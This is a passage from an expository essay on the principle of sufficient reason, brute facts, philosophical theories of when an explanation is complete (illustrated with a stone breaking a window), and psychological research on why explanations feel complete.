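4. Suppose that G is contingent. Then G is one of the parts of C.
5. Whatever explains a conjunction explains each of its parts. So G explains G.
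6. But no contingent truth explains itself. So G can't be contingent.
7. Suppose instead that G is necessary. A sufficient reason entails what it explains, so C follows logically from G.
8. Whatever follows logically from a necessary truth is also necessary. So C is necessary, which contradicts line 2.
9. Therefore, if the principle is true, there is no such thing as C. There are no contingent truths to join together, and every truth is necessary.

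In a world with only three contingent truths, p, q and r, any contingent explanation of "p and q and r" must be made up of those same truths, so it must at least partly explain itself. A necessary explanation could not have been false, so if it guarantees p, then p could not have been false either and is not contingent.

If the argument works, either there are brute facts or everything that happens had to happen, including the breakdown of Ana's bus. Most people would rather accept that there are brute facts.

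#### An explanation need not entail what it explains

Line 7 is probably the most common target. Pruss (2002), in *Ex Nihilo Nihil Fit*, argues that good explanations often don't entail what they explain. Gravity and the planets' initial positions and velocities explain why the planets move in ellipses, but they don't entail it, because some other force could have interfered. Similarly, a good explanation of why a dog didn't bark is that nothing happened that could have made it bark. But if uncaused events are possible, as opponents of the principle believe, the dog might have barked anyway.

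Pruss therefore thinks that a necessary truth could explain C without making it necessary. His candidate is that God necessarily exists, values certain things and freely chooses what to create. He also argues that van Inwagen must give up one of his own premises, because van Inwagen believes in free choices that nothing earlier determines. If such choices aren't to be random, Pruss says, they must have explanations, even though the chooser's prior state of mind was compatible with choosing differently.

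The example of the planets shows that ordinary explanations don't entail what they explain, but it may not show that such explanations are complete. An astronomer asked why the planets move in ellipses *rather than* in some other way might well add that no other force interfered. Similarly, if the necessary facts about God would have been the same had God created a different world, they don't seem to explain why this world exists rather than that one. Pruss replies that citing the cause and describing its prior state gives a sufficient explanation. Levey's definition of a sufficient reason, however, requires entailment. Pruss's reply therefore saves a principle of sufficient reason, but a weaker one than some defenders of the principle want.

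#### Explaining a conjunction without explaining its parts

Blado attacks line 5, which others have called "unimpeachable". In one of his examples, everyone in Siberia is cold and alert unless they take a certain pill. The pill makes most people warm and alert, but a few cold and tired. Johnny takes it and ends up cold and tired. Blado says the pill explains why Johnny is cold and tired, but not why he is cold, since he would have been cold anyway.

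The example may not be conclusive. The pill explains why Johnny is cold and tired rather than cold and alert, which amounts to explaining his tiredness. If the question is why he is cold and tired rather than warm and alert, the pill seems to be only part of the answer. Even if line 5 sometimes fails, a defender of the principle still has to say how G could explain all of C without explaining the part of C that is G itself.

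A proof by Graham Oppy, which Blado also discusses, may be a better reason for suspicion. It derives the claim that every fact *has* an explanation from the seemingly much weaker claim that every fact *could have had* one. Suppose that p has no explanation. Then "p, and p has no explanation" is a fact, so by the weaker claim there is a possible situation in which something explains it. If explaining a conjunction means explaining its parts, then something explains p in that situation. But p also has no explanation in that situation, which is a contradiction. Either Oppy's result is a surprising discovery about explanation, or line 5 is too strong.

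#### No totality of contingent truths

A different reply is that C doesn't exist even though contingent truths do. *The Principle of Sufficient Reason Defended* (2016), by Tomaszewski, argues for this from Cantor's theorem that any set has more subsets than members. Levey thinks the problem is the idea of "all" contingent truths, rather than their number. If a collection of contingent truths can be joined into a single conjunction, then by the principle of sufficient reason something explains that conjunction. By van Inwagen's own reasoning, this explanation must be contingent and lie outside the collection. So there is always a further contingent truth, and no such collection includes them all.

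This is an elegant way to keep both the principle and contingency. But it commits its defenders to an endless series of ever larger explanations, so it will not satisfy anyone who adopted the principle hoping to reach a final one.

#### Facts that are not apt for explanation

Some philosophers restrict the principle to facts for which it makes sense to request an explanation. According to Billon, Shamik Dasgupta calls the other facts "autonomous". Facts about what something essentially is are natural candidates. For example, one might explain why either the sun is shining or it isn't by citing what "or" and "not" are. If someone then asked why "or" is "or", it would be hard to know what they wanted.

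On this view the chain stops without a brute fact, but it is less clear how the view helps with van Inwagen's argument. If all the exempt facts are necessary, and explanations entail what they explain, then everything that follows from those facts is necessary too, which returns us to line 8. The reply works only if explanations need not entail what they explain or if some exempt facts are contingent, and a contingent fact that doesn't need an explanation looks a lot like a brute fact.

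The same suspicion applies to facts that explain themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks how we are supposed to tell these from facts that have no explanation. Pruss (2009), in *Leibnizian Cosmological Arguments*, recalls a related joke by Schopenhauer, who compared the principle of sufficient reason to a taxi that people take as far as God and then send away. Anyone who stops at a special item has to say what makes it special, beyond their wish to stop there.

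### Brute facts and missing explanations

Part of the positive case for brute facts is that the alternatives are so demanding. People who accept brute facts can believe in contingent truths and reject only the principle of sufficient reason in van Inwagen's argument. They don't need a self-explaining being or an infinite past.

Physics also offers possible examples of brute facts. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, nothing determines which of several possible outcomes occurs. John Norton gives an example from Newtonian physics, in which a ball sits exactly on top of a dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there forever, but they also allow it to start rolling at any moment, in any direction, without anything pushing it. If it rolled north at noon, the laws would not explain why it rolled north rather than south, or at noon rather than a minute later.

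Pruss's strongest objection is that if some contingent facts have no explanation, then perhaps your present experiences have none either, and correspond to nothing outside you. Pruss thinks we can't call this unlikely, because objective probabilities come from laws or tendencies, and neither governs a fact with no explanation. He has a similar worry about choosing between explanations. Investigators usually accept the best available explanation without considering the possibility that there is none. That possibility is simpler than any explanation but explains nothing, so it's not obvious how to compare it with the others.

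This shows that people who believe in brute facts need to say where such facts can occur. They might answer that only the most basic laws, or the beginning of the universe, are brute, and that everything else follows from these with a definite probability. This seems reasonable, although Pruss and Della Rocca would ask what confines brute facts to those places. It would be awkward to answer that nothing does, and any other answer is an explanation that itself needs defending.

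In practice, the harder problem is recognising a brute fact. Pruss borrows an example from Nicholas Rescher, in which the investigators of a plane crash conclude that it had no cause. We would assume they meant that they hadn't found one. When a search fails, the searchers can't tell from the failure alone whether the explanation doesn't exist or is merely well hidden. In Newton's day someone might have taken gravity to be a brute fact, but two centuries later Einstein explained it by the way matter curves space and time.

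A better argument for bruteness would show that no explanation is possible, not just that nobody has one. Norton's dome does this, but only relative to Newton's laws. To conclude that the ball's motion really was brute, we would have to know that those laws were complete, and we know they aren't. So "this has no explanation" is nearly always a much stronger claim than "we don't know the explanation", and it is rarely needed. Someone can usually stop asking for other reasons, such as having answered the original question or reached the limits of their science.

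### Explain, worship or ignore

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Explain/Worship/Ignore?* is about what people do when they reach this point. A member of a prehistoric tribe asks a bearded wise man why water sometimes falls from the sky. The wise man, who has never thought about it before, says the water is the blood of battling sky spirits. When asked where the spirits come from, he whispers, "From the before time."

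Yudkowsky pictures a dialog box with three buttons. *Ignore* means not asking, or not following up. *Explain* means looking for an explanation. *Worship* means enjoying the feeling of mystery, which is what the wise man's whisper encourages. (An answer can also end a conversation without explaining anything, which is a different danger.)

Pressing Explain returns an explanation at best, and then the box comes back, because one can also ignore, worship or try to explain that explanation. Yudkowsky follows the chain from life to chemistry, atoms, electrons and nuclei, quarks and the Big Bang. He then says that continuing must eventually lead to an "Explanation That Needs No Explanation", which may be the only one worth knowing. In the next line he admits that he has just pressed Worship. He would have pressed Explain, which sometimes takes a while, if he had instead said that the situation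 seemed paradoxical and wondered how to resolve it.

The trap works because the sentence about the final explanation sounds like a conclusion, though no argument supports it. But the three options, Explain, Worship and Ignore, don't quite cover every response. Someone who concludes that a fact is brute because the alternatives are worse, or that it isn't the kind of fact explanation applies to, has not ignored the question and needn't feel any awe. They have tried to explain the fact and concluded that there is nothing more to find. They may be wrong, but they can give reasons that others can check.

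Yudkowsky had written that we "must" reach a last explanation, and one commenter asked why there couldn't be infinitely many. Yudkowsky replied that the "must" was ironic and belonged to the Worship option. He said he would find an infinite regress of causes highly curious, and would want to know why it is allowed and why this regress exists rather than some other one. Leibniz had wanted to know the same about the geometry books. Another commenter asked why Yudkowsky considered an infinite regress less likely than a causal loop or an event without a cause.

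## Where theories of explanation put the end

We can explain a broken window without knowing whether the chain of why-questions ever ends. Each of the main philosophical theories of explanation has a rule, sometimes only implied, for when the explanation of one thing is complete. These rules give different results even for a case as simple as a stone breaking a window.

Suppose a boy throws a 200-gram stone at a kitchen window at 15 metres per second, and the window breaks. Suppose also, simplifying a good deal, that a pane of this kind breaks whenever something hits it with more than 10 joules of energy. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times its speed squared, so the stone had ½ × 0.2 × 15² = 22.5 joules, more than twice enough to break the pane.

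### Deducing the outcome

For Hempel and Oppenheim, an explanation is complete when the statement to be explained follows logically from true statements that include at least one law of nature. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model. When a boy's stone breaks a window, the law is that such panes break when struck with more than 10 joules, and the conditions are the kind of pane and the mass and speed of the stone. Together they entail that the window broke, so the explanation is complete without saying why the boy threw the stone or why glass is brittle. "A stone hit it" would be incomplete, because many stones bounce off windows.

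Deduction turned out to be too easy, though. Hempel and Oppenheim already had to exclude arguments like "Everything has mass; if the window has mass, it broke; so the window broke", where the only way to check the second premise is to check whether the window broke. They added a condition to block such arguments, but Sintonen discusses a counterexample by Eberle, Kaplan and Montague that gets round it. Applied to the window, it goes like this:

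1. For any two things, either the first has mass or, if the second is blue, the second broke. (This follows from the law that everything has mass.)
2. If the Moon has mass or the window isn't blue, then the window broke. (This is true simply because the window did break.)
3. Therefore, the window broke.

The argument is valid but explains nothing. Jaegwon Kim found a technical condition that excludes it. Hempel welcomed the condition but wanted a better reason for it than that it worked. Sintonen's reason is that premise 2 follows from the fact that the window broke, so anyone who asks why it broke already knows premise 2 and learns nothing from it.

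The flagpole and its shadow are a more famous problem. The pole's height can be deduced from the shadow's length, or the length from the height, and both deductions satisfy the model, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Mulder (1996), in *Explanation and Ontological Reasoning*, uses a 50-metre tower with the sun at an elevation of 45 degrees, so the shadow is also 50 metres long. Similarly, an investigator might deduce the stone's speed from the damage, but the damage doesn't explain the speed.

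*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) notes that a valid deduction can also include irrelevant premises. If a priest had blessed the stone, it would still be true that panes break when blessed stones hit them with more than 10 joules, and the deduction would still be valid.

A defender can require that the deduction run from causes to effects. This solves the shadow and damage cases but not the blessing case. The defender also gives up defining explanation by logic and laws alone, and most later theories start from causes instead.

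### The whole causal story

Around 1980, Peter Railton described what he called an ideal explanatory text. For any event, it would contain all the causes that led to it, the laws that connect them and the derivation of those laws from deeper ones. If the causes went back forever, the text would have no beginning. The text for the window would cover the boy's aim, the cause of his bad mood, the manufacture of the glass and the forces between its atoms.

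For Railton, only the whole ideal text of an event would be a complete explanation. Nobody could write it, and he didn't expect anyone to try. In his view, people explain an event by giving some information about its ideal text. "A stone hit the window" is a real explanation because it rules out all the texts in which hail or a slammed door did the damage.

Railton's ideal text is not much help in deciding when to stop explaining. Saying that a stone hit the window leaves out nearly everything in the text, and so does a full engineering report. Railton can answer that the text represents what there is to know, and that people's interests determine how much of it they need. But then the stopping point depends on their interests, not on the text. The text may also include irrelevant facts. The Moon's gravity altered the stone's path very slightly, so it presumably belongs in the text, although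 the window would have broken without it.

### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's theory deals with relevance better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out its requirements. An explanation needs a generalisation E = f(C) that connects the effect E with its causes C, together with the actual values of C. The generalisation must also correctly predict how E would change if someone intervened on C. (An intervention is a manipulation that affects E, if at all, only by way of C, as in a well-run experiment.) An explanation that meets these conditions answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. The energy rule answers several about the window:

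| What if… | Energy of the stone | Energy the pane can take | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing had been different? | 22.5 J | 10 J | Breaks |
| the boy had thrown it at 8 m/s? | 6.4 J | 10 J | Survives |
| the stone had weighed 100 g? | 11.25 J | 10 J | Breaks |
| the pane had been toughened? | 22.5 J | 40 J | Survives |
| the stone had been red? | 22.5 J | 10 J | Breaks |

Colour makes no difference, and presumably neither does a blessing, so the explanation leaves both out. The flagpole is no longer a problem either, because raising the pole lengthens the shadow but not vice versa.

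Woodward holds that an explanation is deeper the more of these questions it answers. Galileo's law v = gt gives the speed of a falling body near the ground after time t. Newton's law of gravitation explains the fall more deeply because it also covers what would happen if the Earth had a different mass or the body were much farther away. By this standard, an explanation of the window is complete only to the extent that it covers what could have made a difference.

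This process has no obvious stopping point. A description of every atom in the stone and the pane would answer all the questions in the table and a huge number of others, so it seems that the most detailed explanation must always be the best. Brad Weslake and L. R. Franklin-Hall have both raised this objection. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, adds that the theory has too few constraints on which variables an explanation may use. As a result, it either can't rank the less detailed explanation higher or ranks one that is too abstract highest. The variable "hit hard enough to break" is too abstract in this way. Once we know its value, nothing else matters to whether the window breaks, but citing it explains almost nothing.

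Woodward later replied to the first half of the objection. Given the energy of the impact and the strength of the pane, further facts about atoms make almost no difference to whether the window breaks. The coarser facts screen off the finer ones, just as Ana's bus breakdown screened off the rain, so perhaps we can leave the finer ones out. This seems right for the window, but the variable "hit hard enough to break" screens off the facts about atoms even more thoroughly, so Woodward still needs a separate reason to reject it.

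### Parts that a field accepts

Biologists seldom cite strict laws, and many of their explanations show how something works. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver based a theory of explanation on this in 2000. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016), counts their paper among the most cited ever to appear in *Philosophy of Science*. They hold that to explain something is to describe its mechanism, which consists of parts and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a finishing one. The description stops at the parts that a scientist, research group or field accepts as relatively fundamental or unproblematic.

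The window breaks by roughly this mechanism: the stone bends the pane, which stretches the far side of the glass. A tiny flaw there opens into a crack, which spreads and branches until the pane falls apart. A glazier can stop the explanation there. A materials scientist might continue to the bonds between silicon and oxygen atoms, and a physicist to the electrons that form the bonds.

The same explanation may be complete for a glazier and incomplete for a physicist. In *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, Krickel, de Bruin and Douw point out that if mechanistic explanations are to be objective, where they stop can't depend simply on taste or interest.

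Some mechanists reply that the physicist is explaining something else. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen describe a "cascade" of explanations, each appropriate to its own level. The crack explains why the window broke, and the bonds explain why the crack spread. This fits the earlier suggestion that a further "why?" is usually a new question.

But mechanists also deny that "panes like this break when stones like that hit them" explains the breakage, because it treats the pane as a black box. They then have to say why looking inside the pane improves the explanation but looking inside the crack doesn't improve it further. Franklin-Hall calls this the stop problem and thinks it could lead mechanists to contradict themselves, a risk not faced by people who want every explanation to go down to physics.

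### Removing what makes no difference

Michael Strevens starts with far too much information and removes what isn't needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also illustrates his procedure with a shattering window. For the boy's stone it would go roughly as follows:

1. Collect true statements about the causes that together entail that the window broke. The deduction must follow the direction of causation, so inferring a cause from its effect doesn't count.
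2. Delete every statement that the deduction can do without, such as the colour of the stone or the pull of the Moon.
3. Weaken the others as far as possible. "The stone weighed 200 grams and was travelling at 15 metres per second" becomes "The stone had more than 10 joules of energy."
4. Stop when any further deletion or weakening would ruin the deduction.

The remaining details completely explain why the window broke. Explaining why it broke into exactly twelve pieces requires restoring many of the deleted details.

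Step 3 can go too far. "Either a stone with more than 10 joules or a powerful sonic boom hit the window" is weaker than the statement about the stone and still entails that the window broke, but it's a worse explanation. Strevens therefore requires "cohesion", meaning that the different ways a statement could be true must be similar in terms of fundamental physics. This excludes the example, because stones and sonic booms are not similar in that way.

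It is unclear whether physics provides an objective measure of closeness. Strevens counts aircraft wings made of different materials as close enough. But suppose Billy and Suzy throw nearly identical rocks at a bottle, and Billy's arrives a moment earlier and shatters it. Strevens has to say these two processes are not close, or Suzy's throw would count as a cause too.

Cohesion also creates a problem for the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe the populations of predators and their prey. The equations apply to both lions and zebras and spiders and flies, which are physically dissimilar. Strevens replies that biologists may take the underlying mechanism for granted and explain the rest, although in principle they should fill it in later. Angela Potochnik objects that the scientists who use the equations seem quite satisfied with them as they are. Strevens may still be right that something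 is missing, since it is natural to wonder why such different animals follow the same equations.

### Few patterns, many facts

Philip Kitcher's theory applies to science as a whole. He holds that an explanation is an argument that follows a general pattern, and that the best set of patterns lets us derive the most facts from the fewest patterns. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes this family of theories as valuing a small set of principles that accounts for many seemingly distinct phenomena.

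The pattern for the window might be "O can take an impact of up to L joules; something hit O with more than L joules; so O broke." O could also be a dropped cup or a greenhouse in a hailstorm. The explanation of the window is complete if it fills in every blank and its pattern belongs to the best stock. The theory also rules out explaining a flagpole's height by its shadow. A pattern that derives heights from shadows works only for things that cast them. The shadow pattern is unnecessary because a pattern that derives heights from how people built things covers those cases and the rest.

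So nobody can tell whether an explanation is complete by examining only the explanation. Woodward's theory also implies that covering more cases doesn't by itself make an explanation deeper. If neuroscientists understand a circuit in one kind of animal and then find it in twenty others, they learn nothing new about what the first circuit's behaviour depends on. Similarly, facts about greenhouses seem to have no bearing on why the boy's stone broke the kitchen window.

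Woodward's point seems stronger for the kitchen window. A follower of Kitcher could answer that seeing cups, greenhouses and windows as cases of one pattern leaves us with fewer separate facts to accept, which no study of a single window could achieve. That is a gain, but it mostly helps explain why brittle things in general behave as they do, which is a different question.

### Whether more detail is better

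These theories disagree about how to treat true details that an explanation leaves out. The main example in the debate is Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The model included the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but didn't specify the molecular mechanism responsible. Craver concluded that it was only a "mechanism sketch". He wanted explanations in neuroscience to describe "all and only" the relevant features, as Baumgartner and Casini (2025) report in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*.

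Elliott Sober argues more generally that adding lower-level detail never harms an explanation, and that the worst one can say of the result is that it "explains too much". Lauren Ross's work on disease suggests otherwise. Smoking accounts for most cases of lung cancer, but any single carcinogen in tobacco smoke accounts for only some of them. Replacing "smoking" with the name of one chemical therefore gives a more detailed explanation that covers fewer cases.

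Robert Batterman and Collin Rice have criticised mechanists for implying that more accurate detail is always better, and Arnon Levy complains that they leave no room for the "explanatory fruits of abstracting away from structural detail". Kohar (2018) quotes both criticisms in *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts*. The critics' case is strongest where very different things behave alike. For example, magnets and fluids follow similar laws near certain critical temperatures. Physicists explain this by using renormalisation, a mathematical technique, to show that most of the physical differences between them don't affect this behaviour, so describing each substance in more detail would only obscure the explanation.

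Craver and David Kaplan replied in "Are More Details Better?" (2020) that mechanists never wanted more detail of every kind. They define completeness relative to a contrast. The complete mechanism for P rather than P′ consists of all and only the factors relevant to that difference. They call this "Salmon-completeness", after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. On their account, a model with more of the *relevant* details has more explanatory force, other things being equal.

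According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver has also said that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists leave out details for legitimate practical reasons.

Kohar and Beate Krickel turned the idea of a contrast into a procedure, which Krickel and colleagues illustrate with the question of why a neuron's pulse always peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher. Applied to the window, it has four steps:

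1. Describe the mechanism by which the window broke.
2. Consider all the mechanisms by which it would have survived, such as a slower stone, a lighter stone or a tougher pane.
3. Find the one most similar to what actually happened, perhaps the same stone arriving at just under 10 metres per second.
4. List the differences between this mechanism and the actual one, and keep only those that hold for every mechanism in step 2.

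The slower speed doesn't make the final list, because a tougher pane could have survived the stone at full speed. The surviving windows have in common only that the pane could withstand the impact. The answer is then that the window broke because the impact exceeded the pane's strength, which is uncomfortably close to saying that it was "hit hard enough to break". A narrower contrast gives a more informative answer. If we hold the stone and the pane fixed, the window broke because the stone was travelling at more than 10 metres per second. So the procedure determines which details to include, but how informative the answer is depends a good deal on the choice of contrast.

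Kohar sees a further difficulty with giving each contrast its own mechanism. A car travelling at 90 kilometres per hour could have been doing 88 or 80 or standing still, so it would have infinitely many mechanisms, most of them made of the same parts. Kohar prefers to say that the car has one mechanism, which can be described more or less completely, and that people who answer a particular why-question take what they need from the description. A complete description would resemble Railton's ideal text on a smaller scale.

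The meaning of "relevant" is also unclear. It can't cover everything that makes any difference. The exact forces between molecules slightly affect how a gas behaves, but physicists usually explain its behaviour by the motion of its molecules without specifying those forces. Mechanists want a rule that ranks this explanation above the bare gas laws without requiring it to specify the forces.

Kohar and Krickel suggest that an explanation should go down to the points where an intervention would produce the phenomenon with the least effort. But Krickel and colleagues concede that these points may depend on which experimental tools are available, so where an explanation stops is still partly a practical matter.

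### What a mechanist may leave out

Franklin-Hall's complaint is that mechanists have no adequate rule for separating good descriptions of a mechanism from bad ones, and so no rule for what to leave out. The example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between cells, after neurotransmitters reach its other end. In the textbook explanation, channels open and let sodium in, more channels open in turn along the cell, calcium enters at the far end, and small sacs there release their contents. Franklin-Hall compares this with three other models that are also true of the cell and connect the same input with the same output:

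- The first mentions a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the arrival of neurotransmitters but has no effect on what follows, and goes from the vibration to the entry of calcium.
- The second divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
- The third describes the interactions of all the atoms.

All three look like poor explanations. An independent theory of causation, such as Woodward's, can exclude the vibration. For the chunks, Craver offers several tests of whether something is a real part. Scientists should be able to detect it with different kinds of instrument and use it to change other things. It should also exist under normal conditions and have stable properties.

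Franklin-Hall argues that a quarter of a neuron does as well on these tests as an ion channel. The quarter-neuron also passes Craver's test of "mutual manipulability", which requires that changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole and vice versa. Franklin-Hall compares the reply that good parts are the ones scientists accept to saying that a species is whatever taxonomists recognise as a species.

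Craver and Kaplan's contrasts help rule out most detail about individual atoms, since it has nothing to do with whether the cell releases neurotransmitters. They help less with the cell's quarters, because a cell that is releasing neurotransmitters differs from a resting one in the state of its quarters as well as its channels. Woodward's test may do better here, because working out what would happen if a drug blocked the channels requires knowing about the channels, not just the quarters. By the same test, however, knowing about the atoms would be better than knowing about the channels.

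Even with a satisfactory rule, a scientist would have to show that a particular explanation meets it. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, notes that theories of mechanistic explanation don't specify how, and proposes using mathematical simulations to test whether the factors in an explanation are sufficient. If the window broke in a simulation that used only the measured mass and speed of the stone and the strength of the glass, this would be evidence that nothing essential was missing. It wouldn't show which factors were unnecessary, because the window would also break in a simulation that included the colour of the stone.

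## Why feeling finished is a poor guide

People mostly stop asking questions when an explanation seems complete to them, and hardly anyone checks it by running a simulation or applying a philosopher's rule. Psychologists have studied what makes an explanation seem complete.

### One connected story

In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani propose that people picture an explanation as a small mental model of causes and effects, and judge it complete if everything fits into one model. Suppose you start sneezing on a walk in the woods. "Being outside made you breathe in pollen, and the pollen made you sneeze" describes a single sequence of events. "Being outside made you sneeze, and having a cold made you sneeze" describes two separate possibilities, so the theory predicts that people will find it less complete.

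To test this, Korman and Khemlani asked 51 people to imagine they were teachers marking students' explanations of an event, C. The events involved made-up things, such as a factory device called a Zindo, so background knowledge was little help. Participants rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). A second experiment, with 50 people, left out one-step explanations.

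| Explanation of C | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| A causes C | 2.71 | – |

Chains were rated highest both times, but only a little above the midpoint. According to the theory, "A causes C" (bottom row) should seem complete because it needs only one model, yet it got the lowest rating. Korman and Khemlani treat single-step explanations as an exception.

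The third row may also have a simpler explanation. If the question is why C happened, half of that answer, "A causes B", is irrelevant. This doesn't apply to the second row, where both causes are relevant to C. *New theory on explanatory completeness* summarises later experiments in which the same researchers used explanations with an outright gap, such as "A causes X, and B causes C". People again preferred the connected versions, so they do seem to notice when a chain is broken.

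### More causes or fewer

People's preferences about the number of causes are less clear. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes an experiment by Lombrozo in which participants diagnosed an alien that had two symptoms. Participants preferred one disease that caused both symptoms to two diseases that caused one each, unless the pair was at least ten times more probable.

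Zemla and colleagues found the opposite when they used real questions. One was why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. Some participants read that ethnic minorities and rural people were exempt. Others read that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine. A third group read both explanations joined. Across six such questions, 75 of the 90 participants gave the joined explanations higher ratings on average than the single ones.

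Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. This could reconcile the two results, because in Lombrozo's experiment either diagnosis already guaranteed the symptoms. But Zemla's participants also seem to have accepted the causes without checking them. In one explanation, China's population was growing partly because the death rate had fallen, but the rate had risen slightly since the policy began.

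Lim and Oppenheimer also suggest that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. They had 286 people read descriptions of events, such as a university having a great year, with either one detail or three. On a nine-point scale, people expected a satisfying explanation to have a complexity of 4.95 after one detail and 5.59 after three. Length alone probably doesn't account for this, because another 253 people read descriptions with the same number of details and expected a more complex explanation when the news was mixed (5.67) than when it was all good or all bad (5.15).

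The complexity of people's own explanations matched the complexity of the events less clearly. When 201 participants wrote explanations, they used about 31 words for complex events and 26 for simple ones, but gave almost the same number of causes (1.29 and 1.26). In the most direct test, 523 people rated how satisfied they were with explanations that others had written. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for complex events and 0.24 for simple ones. Lim and Oppenheimer call this modest support for their hypothesis. It also supports Zemla and colleagues, since more complex explanations were more satisfying even when the event was simple.

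None of these preferences is a reliable sign that an explanation is complete. One loose cable can cause a complicated failure, and an explanation that adds three more causes would be worse, even if people found it more satisfying.

### Stopping when the story is plausible

These experiments used short texts that someone else had prepared, whereas *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) examines how people explain real, surprising events. In the model, people build a story that leads from a starting state to the surprising one, and try to imagine how each state could have produced the next. If they can't, they look for more information, make an assumption, question the data or try a different story. They stop deepening the story once it seems plausible enough.

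Klein and colleagues give the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilot climbed so steeply that the plane stalled. The obvious gap in this story is why a pilot would keep climbing despite a stall warning. They fill this gap with two facts. Crews had come to believe that this type of plane could not stall. The warning also stopped when the plane was flying extremely slowly and came back when the crew lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. With these additions the crash makes sense, and many readers would stop there.

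The evidence for the model is thin. It comes from 23 written accounts, which the researchers chose largely for convenience and richness of detail. One researcher read the accounts and tried to imagine himself as the person seeking an explanation in each, but nobody measured when people actually stopped seeking one.

Even if the model is right about when people stop, that doesn't mean they should stop there. In another of the 23 cases, the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, had to decide in 1988 whether an approaching aircraft was an airliner or a military plane about to attack. Each story conflicted with some of the data, but the airliner story took more effort to reconcile, so the captain rejected it, and the ship shot down an Iranian airliner.

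### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also be wrong about whether they have an explanation at all. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002 in a series of studies. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
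3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work, with each step causing the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. A later calculation from two of their studies found a drop of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating before explaining is higher than about 69% of the ratings afterwards. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't be the whole cause.

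Other researchers have since found the illusion in children, in experts and in people's understanding of policy proposals. Its strength varies. In one study that Gaviria and Corredor cite, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field but not everyday ones such as WiFi. Gaviria and Corredor tested 255 students on events in their country's history. They expected a larger illusion for topics that people feel they ought to understand, especially when participants had to rate their understanding while doing a memory task. Neither factor had a direct effect. In an exploratory analysis, however, students who did worse on the memory task showed a larger illusion.

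It's less certain why the ratings fall. The usual view is that people notice specific gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain something. But Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2022), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers the ratings. Someone who has just struggled to explain how a zip works may lower their rating for a speedometer without noticing a specific gap in what they know about it.

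People may also be answering a different question when they first rate their understanding. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while holding a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to connect it, not how radio waves carry sound. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people confuse these two kinds of understanding, and report less understanding when the question is clearly about the mechanism. So part of the first rating may be an accurate report of knowing how to use a zip. This makes the illusion more understandable, but the first rating is still no better a sign that the person could explain the mechanism.

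Other people's knowledge can have a similar effect. Brown University (2016) describes experiments in which Sloman and Rabb told volunteers about invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, without explaining them. Volunteers rated their own understanding higher if they heard that scientists understood the phenomenon. The ratings were low, and the effect was small but consistent.

Trying to write out the explanation is an easy way to find some of these errors, but the benefit may not last. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports that a second session of explaining lowered people's ratings of their own understanding even more than the first had, so they had apparently become overconfident again in between.

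### Words that end the questions

Sometimes a single word is enough to make an explanation more satisfying. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, compared three ways of explaining why alcohol promotes cancer:

- An open tautology: it is a substance that promotes cancer.
- A tautology hidden in a label: it is a carcinogen.
- A proper explanation: its metabolic products damage the DNA in cells.

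"Carcinogen" just means something that promotes cancer, so the second answer contains no more than the first. Aslanov and Guerra wrote 24 such sets, on subjects from chemistry to linguistics, and asked students in Chile and Russia how satisfactory they found the explanations on a scale from 1 to 7. After exclusions, each group had 48 students. Their estimates imply roughly these averages:

| Explanation | Chile | Russia |
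| --- | --- | --- |
| Open tautology | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Label | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Proper explanation | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Students did rate the proper explanations highest, so their sense of satisfaction had some value. But using a technical label to say the same thing raised ratings by almost one point in Chile and almost two in Russia. Aslanov and Guerra found no detectable effect of knowing the labels' definitions, but their study had only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, so it can't show whether labels work only on students who don't know what they mean.

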